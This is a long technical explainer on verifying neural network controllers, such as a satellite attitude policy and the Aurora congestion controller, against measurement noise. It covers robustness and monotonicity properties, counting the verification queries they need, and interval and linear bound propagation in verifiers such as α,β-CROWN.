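# Verifying Neural Network Controllers Under Noisy Measurements Before Deployment

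## Learned controllers, feedback and measurement noise

A neural network controller is a neural network that sets the actions of another system, such as the torque on a satellite's wheels, the bitrate of a video stream or the rate at which a computer sends data. Engineers train most of these networks by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes those that earn a high numerical reward more likely. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy the recorded decisions of an expert or an older controller. Both methods produce a decision rule spread over thousands of numerical weights, so engineers cannot check it for mistakes by reading it.

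Formal verification is one answer to this. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network, or the network together with the system it drives, meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range, or to find an input that breaks the requirement. Measurement error complicates verification because a controller acts on readings rather than the true state, and a requirement that holds for exact readings can fail when the readings are slightly off.

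### The loop

The plant is the system being controlled. Sensors measure the plant, and the trained network, called the policy or controller, turns the measurements into an action. The action changes the plant and therefore the next measurement. The plant and policy together form the closed loop.

In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that they trained in simulation and first tested in orbit on 30 October 2025, aboard the 4.2 kg satellite InnoCube. Its task is to turn the satellite to a commanded orientation and hold it there. Once a second, the onboard software reads rotation rates from a gyroscope and adds them up over time to estimate the orientation. The policy receives 39 numbers, including the orientation error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field, and returns a torque for each of three reaction wheels. A reaction wheel is a flywheel. When it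 speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other, and the turn shows up in the next gyroscope reading.

The networking example is Aurora, a congestion controller that Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) presented in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. A congestion controller decides how fast a computer sends packets over a shared network path. Here the plant is the path, including its links, queues and other traffic, and the sensor is the stream of acknowledgements from the receiver. Aurora divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each: the trend of the delay, the ratio of the mean delay to the smallest delay observed so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. The policy takes a short history of these statistics and outputs a change in the sending rate. Sending faster lengthens the queues, which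 raises the delay in the next interval.

### From measurements to an action

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, writes layer *l* as

z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾,  x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(z⁽ˡ⁾),

where W holds the weights, b holds constant offsets, and σ is an activation function that acts on each number separately. The last layer skips σ, and its z is the output. The most common activation in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear: it has a constant slope as long as no neuron crosses zero, and a new slope once one does. Take a network with a single measurement m and two hidden neurons:

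h₁ = max(0, m),  h₂ = max(0, m − 1),  u = h₁ − h₂.

The action u is 0 when m is below 0 and equals m when m is between 0 and 1. When m is above 1, both neurons' outputs rise together, so u stays at 1.

Real policies have more neurons, though control policies often don't have very many. The InnoCube policy has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and uses SiLU, a smooth activation, instead of ReLU. Aurora has two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, and uses the hyperbolic tangent. The choice of activation affects verification because, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out, most verification methods assume a particular class of network, typically ReLU.

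When a policy chooses from a list of actions, the network has one output neuron per action, and the action with the highest score is chosen (argmax). Pensieve, a controller for video streaming, scores six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. During training, many such policies pick at random in proportion to the scores, but Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, observe that in deployment they commonly take the top-scoring action. The scores vary continuously with the measurements, but near a tie, an arbitrarily small change in a reading can switch which action is chosen. The two tied actions can be far apart, and one wireless controller in their study jumps from 3 resource units to 29.

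Other policies output a control value directly. Each InnoCube output lies between −1 and 1 and scales the maximum wheel torque. Aurora's network outputs the mean of a normal distribution over an action a, and a positive a multiplies the sending rate by 1 + 0.025a. These network outputs cannot jump as the input changes, though they can change steeply.

### Where measurement error comes from

Djebko and colleagues recorded the gyroscope in a vacuum chamber and split its error into a bias that stays nearly constant through a manoeuvre and white noise that is independent at each reading. In their training model, which includes a safety factor of 1.2, the white noise has a standard deviation of roughly 0.01 degrees per second on each axis, while that of the bias ranges from 0.014 to 0.098. The software adds up the measured rates to estimate orientation, so the bias accumulates. Over a minute,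 the white noise mostly cancels and leaves an orientation error of about a tenth of a degree, while an uncorrected bias of 0.098 degrees per second leaves almost six degrees. The wheel speed readings, which are also inputs to the policy, can glitch. During one test, the measured speed of a wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute while the satellite's orientation showed no reaction, so the jump existed only in the reading.

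In networks, measurement noise comes mostly from timing errors. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on links with delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds and found that it did poorly at 1 millisecond, because packet processing in the test environment added about a millisecond of noise that the training simulator lacked. An extra millisecond changes the delay ratio by 2% on a 50-millisecond path but can double it on a 1-millisecond path, which makes an empty queue look like a full one. Other timing errors come from receivers that delay acknowledgements, congestion on the return path, and the operating system's scheduling of programs.

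Summarizing delay over a time window suppresses jitter but introduces another error, because the controller receives a value that describes a past interval and partly hides brief changes within it. Aurora uses the mean delay over an interval. The "canonical" controllers in *Contracts* (2025), a study of trade-offs in congestion control, use the smallest delay since their last update.

The simplest mathematical model combines all these errors into one term. The reading equals the true value plus an error v, whose size never exceeds a noise bound ε. (Lost packets and misread camera images do not fit this form.) Even a small ε can make a controller perform badly. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) added random noise of at most 5% to the delay reading of Orca, a learned congestion controller that adjusts the window of an older hand-written one. Without the noise, Orca used most of the available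 capacity. With it, Orca kept the window small even when the readings indicated short queues, and left much of the link unused. The test used one synthetic trace, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is. Hand-written controllers can also be sensitive to noise. In the *Contracts* experiments, small delay jitter led two of them, Cubic and Copa, to starve one of the competing data flows, but people can analyse a hand-written rule on paper, unlike a neural network.

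### Why feedback magnifies error

A one-line plant is enough to show the mechanism. Let x be the deviation from the target and u the action:

next x = 1.1x + u,  u = −k(x + v),  |v| ≤ ε.

Without any action the deviation grows by 10% per step. The policy measures x with an error v and pushes back with strength k. Substituting u gives

next x = (1.1 − k)x − kv.

If v is zero, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1 − k, and the loop is stable for both k = 0.6 and k = 2.0. For k = 0.6 the factor is 0.5, so the deviation halves at every step. For k = 2.0 it is −0.9, so the action overshoots the target each time, but the size of the deviation still shrinks by a tenth.

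Noise can increase the size of the deviation by as much as kε at each step. The largest deviation r that noise can sustain satisfies r = |1.1 − k|r + kε, which gives r = kε / (1 − |1.1 − k|).

| Strength k | Factor per step without noise | Largest change that noise makes to the action | Largest sustained deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6ε | 1.2ε |
| 2.0 | −0.9 | 2ε | 20ε |

The stronger controller's policy, taken alone, is a little over three times as sensitive as the weaker one's. In the feedback loop, its error is almost seventeen times as large, because with a factor of 0.9 old errors fade slowly and new ones add to them.

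The pattern of the errors also matters, because the k = 2.0 loop deviates by 20ε only when the error changes sign at every step, in time with the overshoot. A constant error of ε pushes that loop off target by only about 1.05ε, compared with 1.2ε at k = 0.6, so a bench test with a steady sensor offset would wrongly rank the k = 2.0 controller as the better one. Independent random errors, spread evenly between −ε and ε, give the k = 2.0 loop a standard deviation of about 2.6ε, so an engineer could simulate it for a very long time without coming near 20ε.

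A neural policy's slope varies across its operating range, so no single k describes it. The policy may behave like k = 0.6 in one region and k = 2.0 in another, and average performance does not distinguish the two.

### Testing and proof

Testing means running the controller on chosen cases. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) reports that in flight, the InnoCube policy came within one degree on every axis in all seven repeated trials. The satellite's conventional controller, which its designers had not tuned for high accuracy, did so in three of seven. These results are good evidence that training in simulation carried over to orbit, but thin evidence about rare combinations of errors. The recorded orientation also comes from the same gyroscope that feeds the policy, so a slow drift in the gyroscope's estimate could turn the satellite away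 from its target without appearing in the record. Djebko and colleagues, who had no accurate external reference on board, set out to evaluate only relative control performance.

Simulation allows many more runs, and they can be chosen more cleverly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers methods that search for any failure, look for the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. A search that chooses the noise to cause a failure would probably find the alternating pattern in the example above, while random sampling would not. But if the search finds no failure, there may still be one among the cases it did not try. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies to learned controllers the old maxim that testing shows the presence of faults and never their absence.

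A proof covers the whole range at once. For k = 2.0, if |x| is at most 20ε, then the next |x| is at most 0.9 · 20ε + 2ε = 20ε. So x stays in this range from every starting point in it and for every sequence of errors up to ε, and no runs are needed to show this. The proof assumes that the growth factor of 1.1 and the error bound ε are correct. If the plant's true growth factor is 1.0, the same controller gives a factor of exactly −1, so old errors never fade and no bound holds.

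### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier can prove the property, find a counterexample (a concrete input that violates the property), or stop without doing either, in which case the verdict is "unknown". Zangooei and colleagues call these outcomes safe, unsafe and unknown, and limit each query to 600 seconds. In the field's annual competition, a query describes the counterexample, so "unsat" (no such input exists) means the property is proved and "sat" means it is violated.

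That competition's scoring is a fair guide to how much weight each verdict deserves. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for an unknown, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Under those rules, a tool gains from guessing only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it, and the organisers check that input by running the network on it. A "proved" verdict can't be checked this quickly, so its value depends on whether the verifier is sound.

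Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Neither guarantee is much use without the other, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. In everyday use, "complete" also means that the verifier will, given enough time, either prove or refute any property. Sound and complete methods exist for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, so in practice the running time can increase sharply as the network grows. A complete verifier that runs out of time also returns "unknown".

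Many faster methods give up completeness but keep soundness by over-approximation: they replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain it. In the two-neuron network from before, if m is between 0 and 2, then h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1. A verifier that treats the two neurons separately computes that u = h₁ − h₂ lies between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because the neurons rise together, which this calculation ignores. The computed range is enough to prove that u stays below 3, but not that u stays below 1.5, although that is also true. *FAME* (2026) labels this outcome a "don't know" state. Reporting u = 2 as a violation would be a false alarm, since no input produces it.

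The excess in the computed set grows in a closed loop. Everett notes that the network's output influences its next input, so any excess at one step carries into the set computed at the next.

### Three strengths of claim

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) distinguishes three levels of strength in verification results about controllers.

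The weakest claim concerns only the network: for every measurement in the operating range, an error of at most ε changes the action by at most some stated amount. For the controller with k = 2.0, that amount is 2ε, whatever the plant. The resulting deviation can reach 20ε on the plant above, but the same controller would keep it to about 2.2ε on a plant with a growth factor of 1.9. Teuber and colleagues conclude that analyzing the network alone cannot show that the whole system is safe. Zangooei and colleagues, who check only networks, stress that their result holds for any hidden state of the system, and any history, that could have produced a measurement in the range. Both points hold because a claim about the network needs no model of the plant. This is useful when the plant is hard to model, as the internet is, but it also means that the claim cannot rule out a crash.

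A stronger claim is that the closed loop stays safe for a fixed time. To prove it, the verifier computes the reachable set (all the states the loop can be in) at each step and checks that none of them is unsafe. For example, if the k = 2.0 loop starts at zero, its worst-case deviation after t steps is 20ε(1 − 0.9ᵗ), which is 14.9ε after 13 steps and 15.4ε after 14. If the deviation must stay below 15ε, a proof for 13 steps would be correct, but the loop could fail on the next one. Teuber and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, which must stay safe however long the trip is, whereas guarantees of this kind typically span seconds. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, running the calculation for longer does not solve this, because the approximation errors compound from step to step.

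The strongest safety claim covers all time, and its proof usually relies on an invariant set, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. The band of 20ε in the proof above is an example. If the safety limit is 25ε, a loop that starts in that band stays safe forever, even though the proof covers only one step. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses invariant sets for loops with neural policies. There, someone has to search for the set, whereas the band above followed from a line of algebra. The set must be small enough to exclude every unsafe state and large enough to contain every state that the noise can push the loop into.

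## Writing the property to be checked

A claim about the network alone doesn't require a model of the plant, but it must be exact. To turn "the controller should not overreact to noise" into a formula, an engineer must decide which measurements to cover, how large the noise can be, and how large a change in action is acceptable. A bad choice on any of these can make a correct proof useless.

### Points and ranges

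A point property is a requirement around one fixed input. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the usual form as

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε  implies  ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where x̂ is the fixed input, x is any input near it, and ε and δ are small constants. For a controller that chooses from a list, the requirement is often that the action must not change at all. Zangooei and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that picks action 0 at the measurements (0.8, 1.9) and must still pick it when each measurement shifts by up to 0.1. Earlier checks of Pensieve, the video streaming controller, had the same character: if the buffer holds at most one segment of video and recent throughput has a particular low value, the policy must not choose 4,300 kilobits per second.

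Point properties take fairly little computation to check, but each covers very little of the input range. Suppose a policy has nine inputs, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01. One point property then covers a box with sides of 0.02, and filling the range would take 50⁹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, boxes. Someone also has to pick the points. In supervised learning, a labelled data set supplies both the points and the right answers, but as Zangooei and colleagues note, nobody knows the best action in a given state before reinforcement learning starts.

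The approach would fail even with unlimited computing time. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that if the output must stay the same in a neighbourhood of every input, the network has to give the same output everywhere, because small steps connect any input to any other and none may change the output. Every useful controller gives different outputs for some inputs, so a property that covers a whole range of inputs has to allow some change in the output.

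Symbolic properties cover every input in a range and compare the policy's action at a measurement with its action at a perturbed copy of that measurement. There is no fixed reference action because the action depends on the input, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs, neither of which needs to look wrong by itself. Boetius and Leue use the established term hyperproperty for a requirement that relates several runs of one network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives adaptive cruise control as a case that needs a hyperproperty, because similar traffic situations should lead to similar control actions wherever they occur, not only near a few test points.

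Some requirements cover a range but need only one run, because a domain rule already specifies the action. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One of its properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers should state such rules where they can, but few exist for choosing among six bitrates.

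### Robustness and monotonicity

Zangooei and colleagues write a symbolic property as

for all x in X and all s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ:  f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

X is the operating range, π is the policy, and s is a perturbation with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The function f measures the difference between the two actions, and d is the tolerance.

For robustness, every input may shift either way by up to the noise bound, so lᵢ = −ε and uᵢ = ε, and f is the absolute difference. The property becomes

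|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d.

For monotonicity, only one input moves, and only upwards: sᵢ lies between 0 and εᵢ, and all other perturbations are zero. If the action should rise with that input, f is the fall in the action:

π(x) − π(x + s) ≤ d.

For Pensieve, this means that when measured throughput rises, the bitrate may rise by any amount but may fall only within the tolerance. For an action that should fall, such as a sending rate when packet loss increases, the two terms swap places. The sign is easy to get wrong. Zangooei and colleagues reverse the terms in their formula for an increasing policy, which would limit rises instead of falls, although the action pairs they list for Pensieve have the right direction.

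Monotonicity properties were also written for CMARS, a controller that assigns blocks of radio capacity to one "slice" of a mobile network (a group of users with similar needs). CMARS should not assign more capacity to its own slice when other slices need more, and it should not assign less when the radio channel gets worse. Properties of the same form can also change several inputs together or compare the policy with an older controller that engineers trust.

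*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is, in the worst case, exactly as hard as certifying its robustness, so the same solvers apply. The paper stresses that the two specifications differ in meaning, and an engineer who proves one learns nothing about the other.

### Two linked copies

Most verifiers take one network, a range for its inputs and a linear condition on its outputs. A comparison of two runs does not fit this pattern directly, so Zangooei and colleagues build a larger problem that does:

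1. Duplicate the policy, so that there are two networks with identical weights.
2. Let the inputs of the first copy, x¹, take any value in the operating range.
3. Set the inputs of the second copy to x² = x¹ + s, with s inside its limits.
4. Describe a combination of outputs that would break the property, and have the verifier search for values of x¹ and s that produce it.

Pensieve has 25 inputs, so a robustness search has up to 50 free variables. A monotonicity search that changes only one input has 26.

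In the encoding above, x¹ lies in the range, but x² can fall outside it by up to ε, so the property's writer must decide whether to allow this. Fukuda and colleagues require both inputs to lie inside the range, and Boetius and Leue clip the perturbed input back to the edge. Clipping prevents counterexamples with readings that no sensor could return, such as a negative buffer level. But if real noise can push a reading past the edge, clipping hides any violations that occur there.

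Until recently the standard file format for verification queries, VNN-LIB, could describe only one network with one input and one output. To compare two copies of a network, engineers had to merge them into a single network file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the solver then cannot reuse results from one copy when it analyses the other, and that the file it checks is not the file that runs in operation. Their new version has an "equal-to" declaration, which specifies that both copies are the same model. The new format has been adopted quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version in this format, and a new set of 50 monotonicity problems on the ACAS Xu networks exists only in it.

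### One query for each forbidden pair

A policy that picks the highest-scoring action from a list raises a further difficulty, because over a whole range of inputs the winner is not known in advance. Verifiers do not handle this "highest score" operation well when any action could win. Zangooei and colleagues get around it by fixing the winners. For each pair of actions (i, j) that would break the property, they write a separate query:

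Is there an x¹ in the range and an s within its limits for which action i scores highest in the first copy and action j scores highest in the second?

"Highest score" becomes a list of inequalities. With M actions there are M − 1 for each copy, or ten in all for Pensieve. The split involves no approximation, because the property fails if at least one query has a solution and holds if none has. If any query ends in "unknown" and no solution is found for the others, the property is undecided. The inequalities also allow ties, so a solution may be a point where two scores are equal and the deployed software would pick the other action. Running the policy on the counterexample shows which action it picks.

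The number of queries follows from counting pairs. Among M ordered actions, M − k pairs have a fall of exactly k steps. If every fall of d steps or more is forbidden, the total for one direction is

(M − d) + (M − d − 1) + … + 1 = (M − d)(M − d + 1)/2.

| Controller | M | d | One direction, falls of d or more | One direction, falls of more than d | Robustness, changes of d or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
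| Pensieve | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| CMARS, small | 15 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 56 |
| CMARS, large | 30 | 16 | 105 | 91 | 210 |

Zangooei and colleagues define a violation as a change of "more than d" in their general formula and their descriptions of the properties, but their checks also count a change of exactly d as a violation. The 6, 28 and 105 queries they report match this stricter definition. So does their list of forbidden pairs for Pensieve, where d is three levels, because it includes a fall from 720p to 240p, which is exactly three levels. Their proofs are therefore slightly stronger than stated, but a counterexample with a change of exactly d does not violate the property as written.

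Checking robustness doubles the number of queries because the action may jump in either direction, but much of that work is redundant. If the pair (x, x + s) produces a jump from action 3 to action 29, the same two inputs in reverse order produce a jump from 29 to 3. The two queries can differ only where x + s lies outside the operating range, so an engineer who keeps both inputs inside the range needs only half the queries. This matters because, at ten minutes per query, 210 queries run one after another could take 35 hours.

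Policies with a continuous output, such as Aurora, need no pairs, since the verifier can compare the two output values directly.

### Physical units and the noise bound

Engineers know sensor errors in metres or milliseconds, but most networks receive rescaled numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, call the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the two the "embedding gap". Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind. The sensor reports the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25 metres, and the controller uses the current and the previous reading to adjust the car's sideways velocity. Before the readings reach the network, a function maps the interval from −4 to 4 metres onto 0 to 1:

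network input = (reading + 4)/8.

An error of 0.25 metres is therefore 0.25/8, or about 0.031, in network units. Entering ε = 0.25 would require robustness to an error of two metres, and the check would probably fail unnecessarily. Copying ε = 0.01 from another study would cover only 8 centimetres, less than a third of the real error, so the check might pass when it should not. Each input needs its own bound, equal to its physical error divided by the width of its physical range.

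Vehicle, a tool by Daggitt and colleagues, lets the engineer write the property in metres and include the rescaling function in the specification. A compiler then produces the query in network units. Someone who knows cars but not neural networks can therefore read the property and object to it.

Their property shows where a tolerance can come from. Let c be the controller's output, x the current reading and y the previous one. The network must satisfy

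|c + 2x − y| < 1.25  whenever |x| and |y| are at most 3.25.

In their model, the car's next position is twice its current position, minus its previous position, plus c, plus any change in wind speed. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step, and using readings instead of true positions adds an error of at most 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. With a tolerance of 1.25, the next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. The tolerance is what remains of the 3 metres after subtracting the noise and wind terms. Because it already accounts for the noise, the verifier needs only one copy of the network. This is the best way to choose a tolerance, but it requires a plant model this simple, and nobody has one for the internet.

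A single ε for all inputs is convenient but rarely matches the sensors' noise. Zangooei and colleagues use 0.01 throughout their main checks. Pensieve's robustness property perturbs, among other inputs, the number of segments left in the video. The player knows this number exactly, so a limit of zero would be more accurate for it. For Aurora, the right value depends on the network path, because the same timing noise changes the delay ratio far more on a short path than on a long one.

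Discrete inputs cause a different problem. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a yes/no input that a network receives as 1.0 or 0.0. An exact query would list both values, but each extra alternative adds much more computation to verification, so engineers usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which is meaningless because the input never takes that value.

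A proof for one value of ε also holds for every smaller value. An engineer who is unsure which ε to use can therefore raise it until the proof fails, then compare the largest proven value with the noise listed in the sensor's data sheet.

### How much of the range a proof covers

A wide operating range makes the proof more useful but the search harder. Zangooei and colleagues vary the width by trimming both ends of each input's range. For "60% coverage", they remove the lowest and highest fifths and check the rest.

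These percentages apply to each input separately, so the checked share of the total volume is their product. The version of Aurora in the study has nine inputs, three statistics for each of three intervals. At 70% coverage, the checked region is 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the total volume. For Pensieve, with its six bitrate-availability inputs held fixed, covering 80% of each of the other 19 inputs checks about 1.4% of the volume.

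A proof at 70% could cover much more or much less than 4% of what Aurora will meet in operation, because volume counts all combinations of inputs equally and real measurements cluster. The share could be much higher if the cluster lies in the middle of the range, but there is reason to worry that it is lower. On an idle path that loses no packets, the delay ratio is close to 1, its lowest possible value. The acknowledgement ratio, which Zangooei and colleagues define as packets acknowledged divided by packets sent, is also close to 1, its highest possible value. If the two ranges stop at these limits, trimming both ends of each removes the states of a healthy, uncongested connection.

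The share of recorded measurements that fall inside the checked region is more informative, and an engineer can compute it from logs, but it still depends on the logs being typical. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that the inputs a network will meet in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a small region around each training example, which has the same poor coverage as point properties.

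### Choosing the tolerance

For discrete actions, d counts steps in a list, and the steps may differ in size. In Pensieve, a three-level drop from 1,850 to 300 kilobits per second is a fall of 1,550, while a three-level drop from 4,300 to 1,200 is a fall of 3,100. Because the method lists forbidden pairs one by one, an engineer can just as easily define them by kilobits per second as by levels.

The study sets loose tolerances. For the large CMARS model, d is 16 out of 30 possible allocations, so a policy that passes could still change its allocation by 15 units in response to a 1% input error. A violation at this tolerance is therefore serious, but a pass is weak evidence that the policy behaves smoothly.

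Aurora's tolerance has to be converted into changes in sending rate before anyone can judge it. Zangooei and colleagues count a violation when the output is at least 0.25 in one copy of the network and at most −0.25 in the other. With Aurora's original scaling, the mildest violation is a change from raising the sending rate by 0.6% to lowering it by 0.6%. The property is meant to catch reversals, so it allows large changes that don't reverse direction, such as from a 10% increase to no increase.

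### Passing or failing for the wrong reason

A policy that always chooses the same action satisfies every robustness and monotonicity property. Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the properties as safety checks on policies that already earn high rewards. High average reward rules out a constant policy, but a policy can still choose the same action throughout a part of the range that training rarely visited, and it would pass the checks there too.

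With this tolerance, the monotonicity check detects only sudden drops, so a streaming policy can pass even if it lowers the bitrate as throughput rises. For example, a policy might pick the highest bitrate when throughput is in the lowest sixth of its range, one level less in the next sixth, and so on down to the lowest bitrate. A rise of 0.01 in throughput never lowers the bitrate by more than one level, so this policy passes with ε = 0.01 and d = 3. Raising εᵢ to 0.5 would make it fail, because a rise that large crosses three boundaries. Setting d = 1 would also make it fail, because that forbids any fall under the stricter way of counting. This setting increases the number of queries from 6 to 15.

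A failed check can also mislead, because the counterexample may be an input that could never occur. Pensieve, for example, receives the throughput and download time of each of the last eight segments. Throughput is a segment's size divided by its download time, but a range that limits each input separately also admits impossible histories that combine high throughput with a long download. A verifier may return one of these as a counterexample. Zangooei and colleagues point out that impossible histories do not invalidate a proof, which covers more cases than it needs to. After a failure, the engineer can exclude them with extra constraints and run the check again.

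Such constraints can also encode exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, a policy should lower its sending rate when measured bandwidth falls, except when all the earlier measurements show an upward trend. A short list of linear inequalities removes those histories from the range. But each exclusion is an assumption, and the proof does not apply to any excluded history that occurs in operation.

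### Why bounding the scores is not enough

One could object that the Lipschitz constant is a simpler measure of sensitivity. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never change by more than L times the change in its inputs. Existing methods can compute upper bounds on L without using pairs of actions.

The objection holds for a continuous controller, which is robust if L times ε is no larger than d, but it fails for a controller that picks the action with the highest score. Suppose L is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, so that no score can move by more than 0.001. If allocating 3 units scores 0.5000 and allocating 29 units scores 0.4995, lowering the first score and raising the second by 0.0005 each reverses their order, and the allocation jumps by 26 units even though the Lipschitz bound still holds. Zangooei and colleagues make this argument against using Lipschitz bounds for discrete actions.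 It applies equally to the definition of global robustness in Fukuda and colleagues, which limits the change in a chosen network output. The outputs on ACAS Xu are scores, so proving that property does not rule out a switch in the advice.

A small L is still useful at a single point, because noise cannot change the action there if the top score leads by more than 2Lε. But the top scores tie wherever the winning action changes, and close enough to a tie the lead falls below any fixed positive margin. The tolerance d limits which actions may meet at such a tie, allowing neighbouring bitrates but not the highest and the lowest.

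*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) instead permits the output to change near a boundary as long as the network's confidence, computed from the scores, is low there. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, relax this further and require agreement only when the network is confident about both inputs. They have in mind systems that pass doubtful cases to a person or postpone the decision. A controller in a fast loop usually carries out its top-scoring action even when the lead is narrow, so such a proof would be of little use unless the controller had a fallback for low-confidence readings. If the network never reaches the required confidence in the operating range, the property holds but does not constrain its actions.

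## Checking the network by itself

A noise property, such as robustness to errors of up to ε, covers infinitely many pairs of a measurement x and a perturbed copy x + s, so a verifier has to reason about whole sets of them at once. A policy with two neurons is enough to show how the main algorithms do this:

u(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1),  0 ≤ x ≤ 1,  |s| ≤ 0.1.

The action climbs with slope 2 until x reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1. Suppose the property allows the action to change by at most 0.25. On the slope, an error of 0.1 changes the action by 0.2, and no pair does worse, so the property is true. A verifier has to establish this from the weights alone. Let h₁ and h₂ be the two neurons' outputs at x, and h₁′ and h₂′ their outputs at x + s. The quantity to bound is

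D = (h₁′ − h₂′) − (h₁ − h₂).

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method carries a lower limit (lo) and an upper limit (hi) for every number through the network. If the inputs to a layer lie between lo and hi, then z = Wx + b lies between

W⁺lo + W⁻hi + b  and  W⁺hi + W⁻lo + b,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. The ReLU turns these limits into max(0, lo) and max(0, hi), and the next layer starts from there.

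This example uses the earlier two-neuron network with a rescaled input, so the computed action at x again lies between −1 and 2. The perturbed reading ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so the computed second action lies between −1.2 and 2.2. Subtracting one range from the other gives a D between −3.2 and 3.2, and 3.2 is almost thirteen times the permitted change.

The calculation does not account for the fact that both neurons in a copy rise together, or that both copies receive the same x. Better bounds on each copy would fix only the first problem, because the exact range of the action is 0 to 1 in each copy, and subtracting these ranges as if the copies were independent still gives −1 to 1.

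Splitting the range of x into small pieces isn't enough either. Even at exactly x = 0.8, the error alone moves h₁′ between 1.4 and 1.8 and h₂′ between 0.4 and 0.8, so the computed change is ±0.4 although the true change is zero. The verifier also has to split the range of s. For x between 0.6 and 1, where the action is constant, a regular grid needs 42 boxes to get the computed change below 0.25.

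### Linear bounds

The most successful verifiers keep formulas instead of numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the version in α,β-CROWN, a verifier that handles neural networks and control formulas built from them. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For a neuron whose input z lies between lo and hi:

- if hi ≤ 0, then h = 0;
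- if lo ≥ 0, then h = z;
- if lo < 0 < hi, then αz ≤ h ≤ hi(z − lo)/(hi − lo), for any α from 0 to 1.

The first two cases are exact. The approximation comes only from neurons in the third case, which are on for some inputs in the range and off for others.

The verifier then works backwards from the output. Suppose it wants a lower bound on a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs, with weights a. Where a weight is positive it substitutes the neuron's lower line, and where it is negative the upper line. If the lines have slopes p (lower) and q (upper) and offsets r and t, the update is

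g = a⁺p + a⁻q,  new a = gW,  new constant = old constant + a⁺r + a⁻t + gb.

Here a⁺p means that each weight multiplies its own neuron's slope. The new a applies to the outputs of the layer before, and the step repeats until only the network's inputs are left. The result is a linear function that never exceeds the true output in the range. Its minimum over a box occurs where every input with a positive coefficient is at lo and the rest are at hi. Swapping the lines gives an upper bound. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. It needs lo and hi for every neuron beforehand, and running the same procedure on the part of the network that ends at each neuron gives the tightest values.

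For the example, 2x is never negative, so h₁ is exactly 2x. The other three neurons are undecided over the full range. To bound D from above, the verifier uses the upper lines of h₁′ and h₂ and the lower line of h₂′:

D ≤ (11/12)(2x + 2s + 0.2) − α(2x + 2s − 1) − 2x + x.

The largest value of the right-hand side is 1.2 for both α = 0 and α = 1. With α = 5/12, the terms in x cancel, leaving D ≤ s + 0.6, which is at most 0.7. A similar calculation gives a lower bound of −0.7. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α by gradient ascent, hence the first letter of its name.

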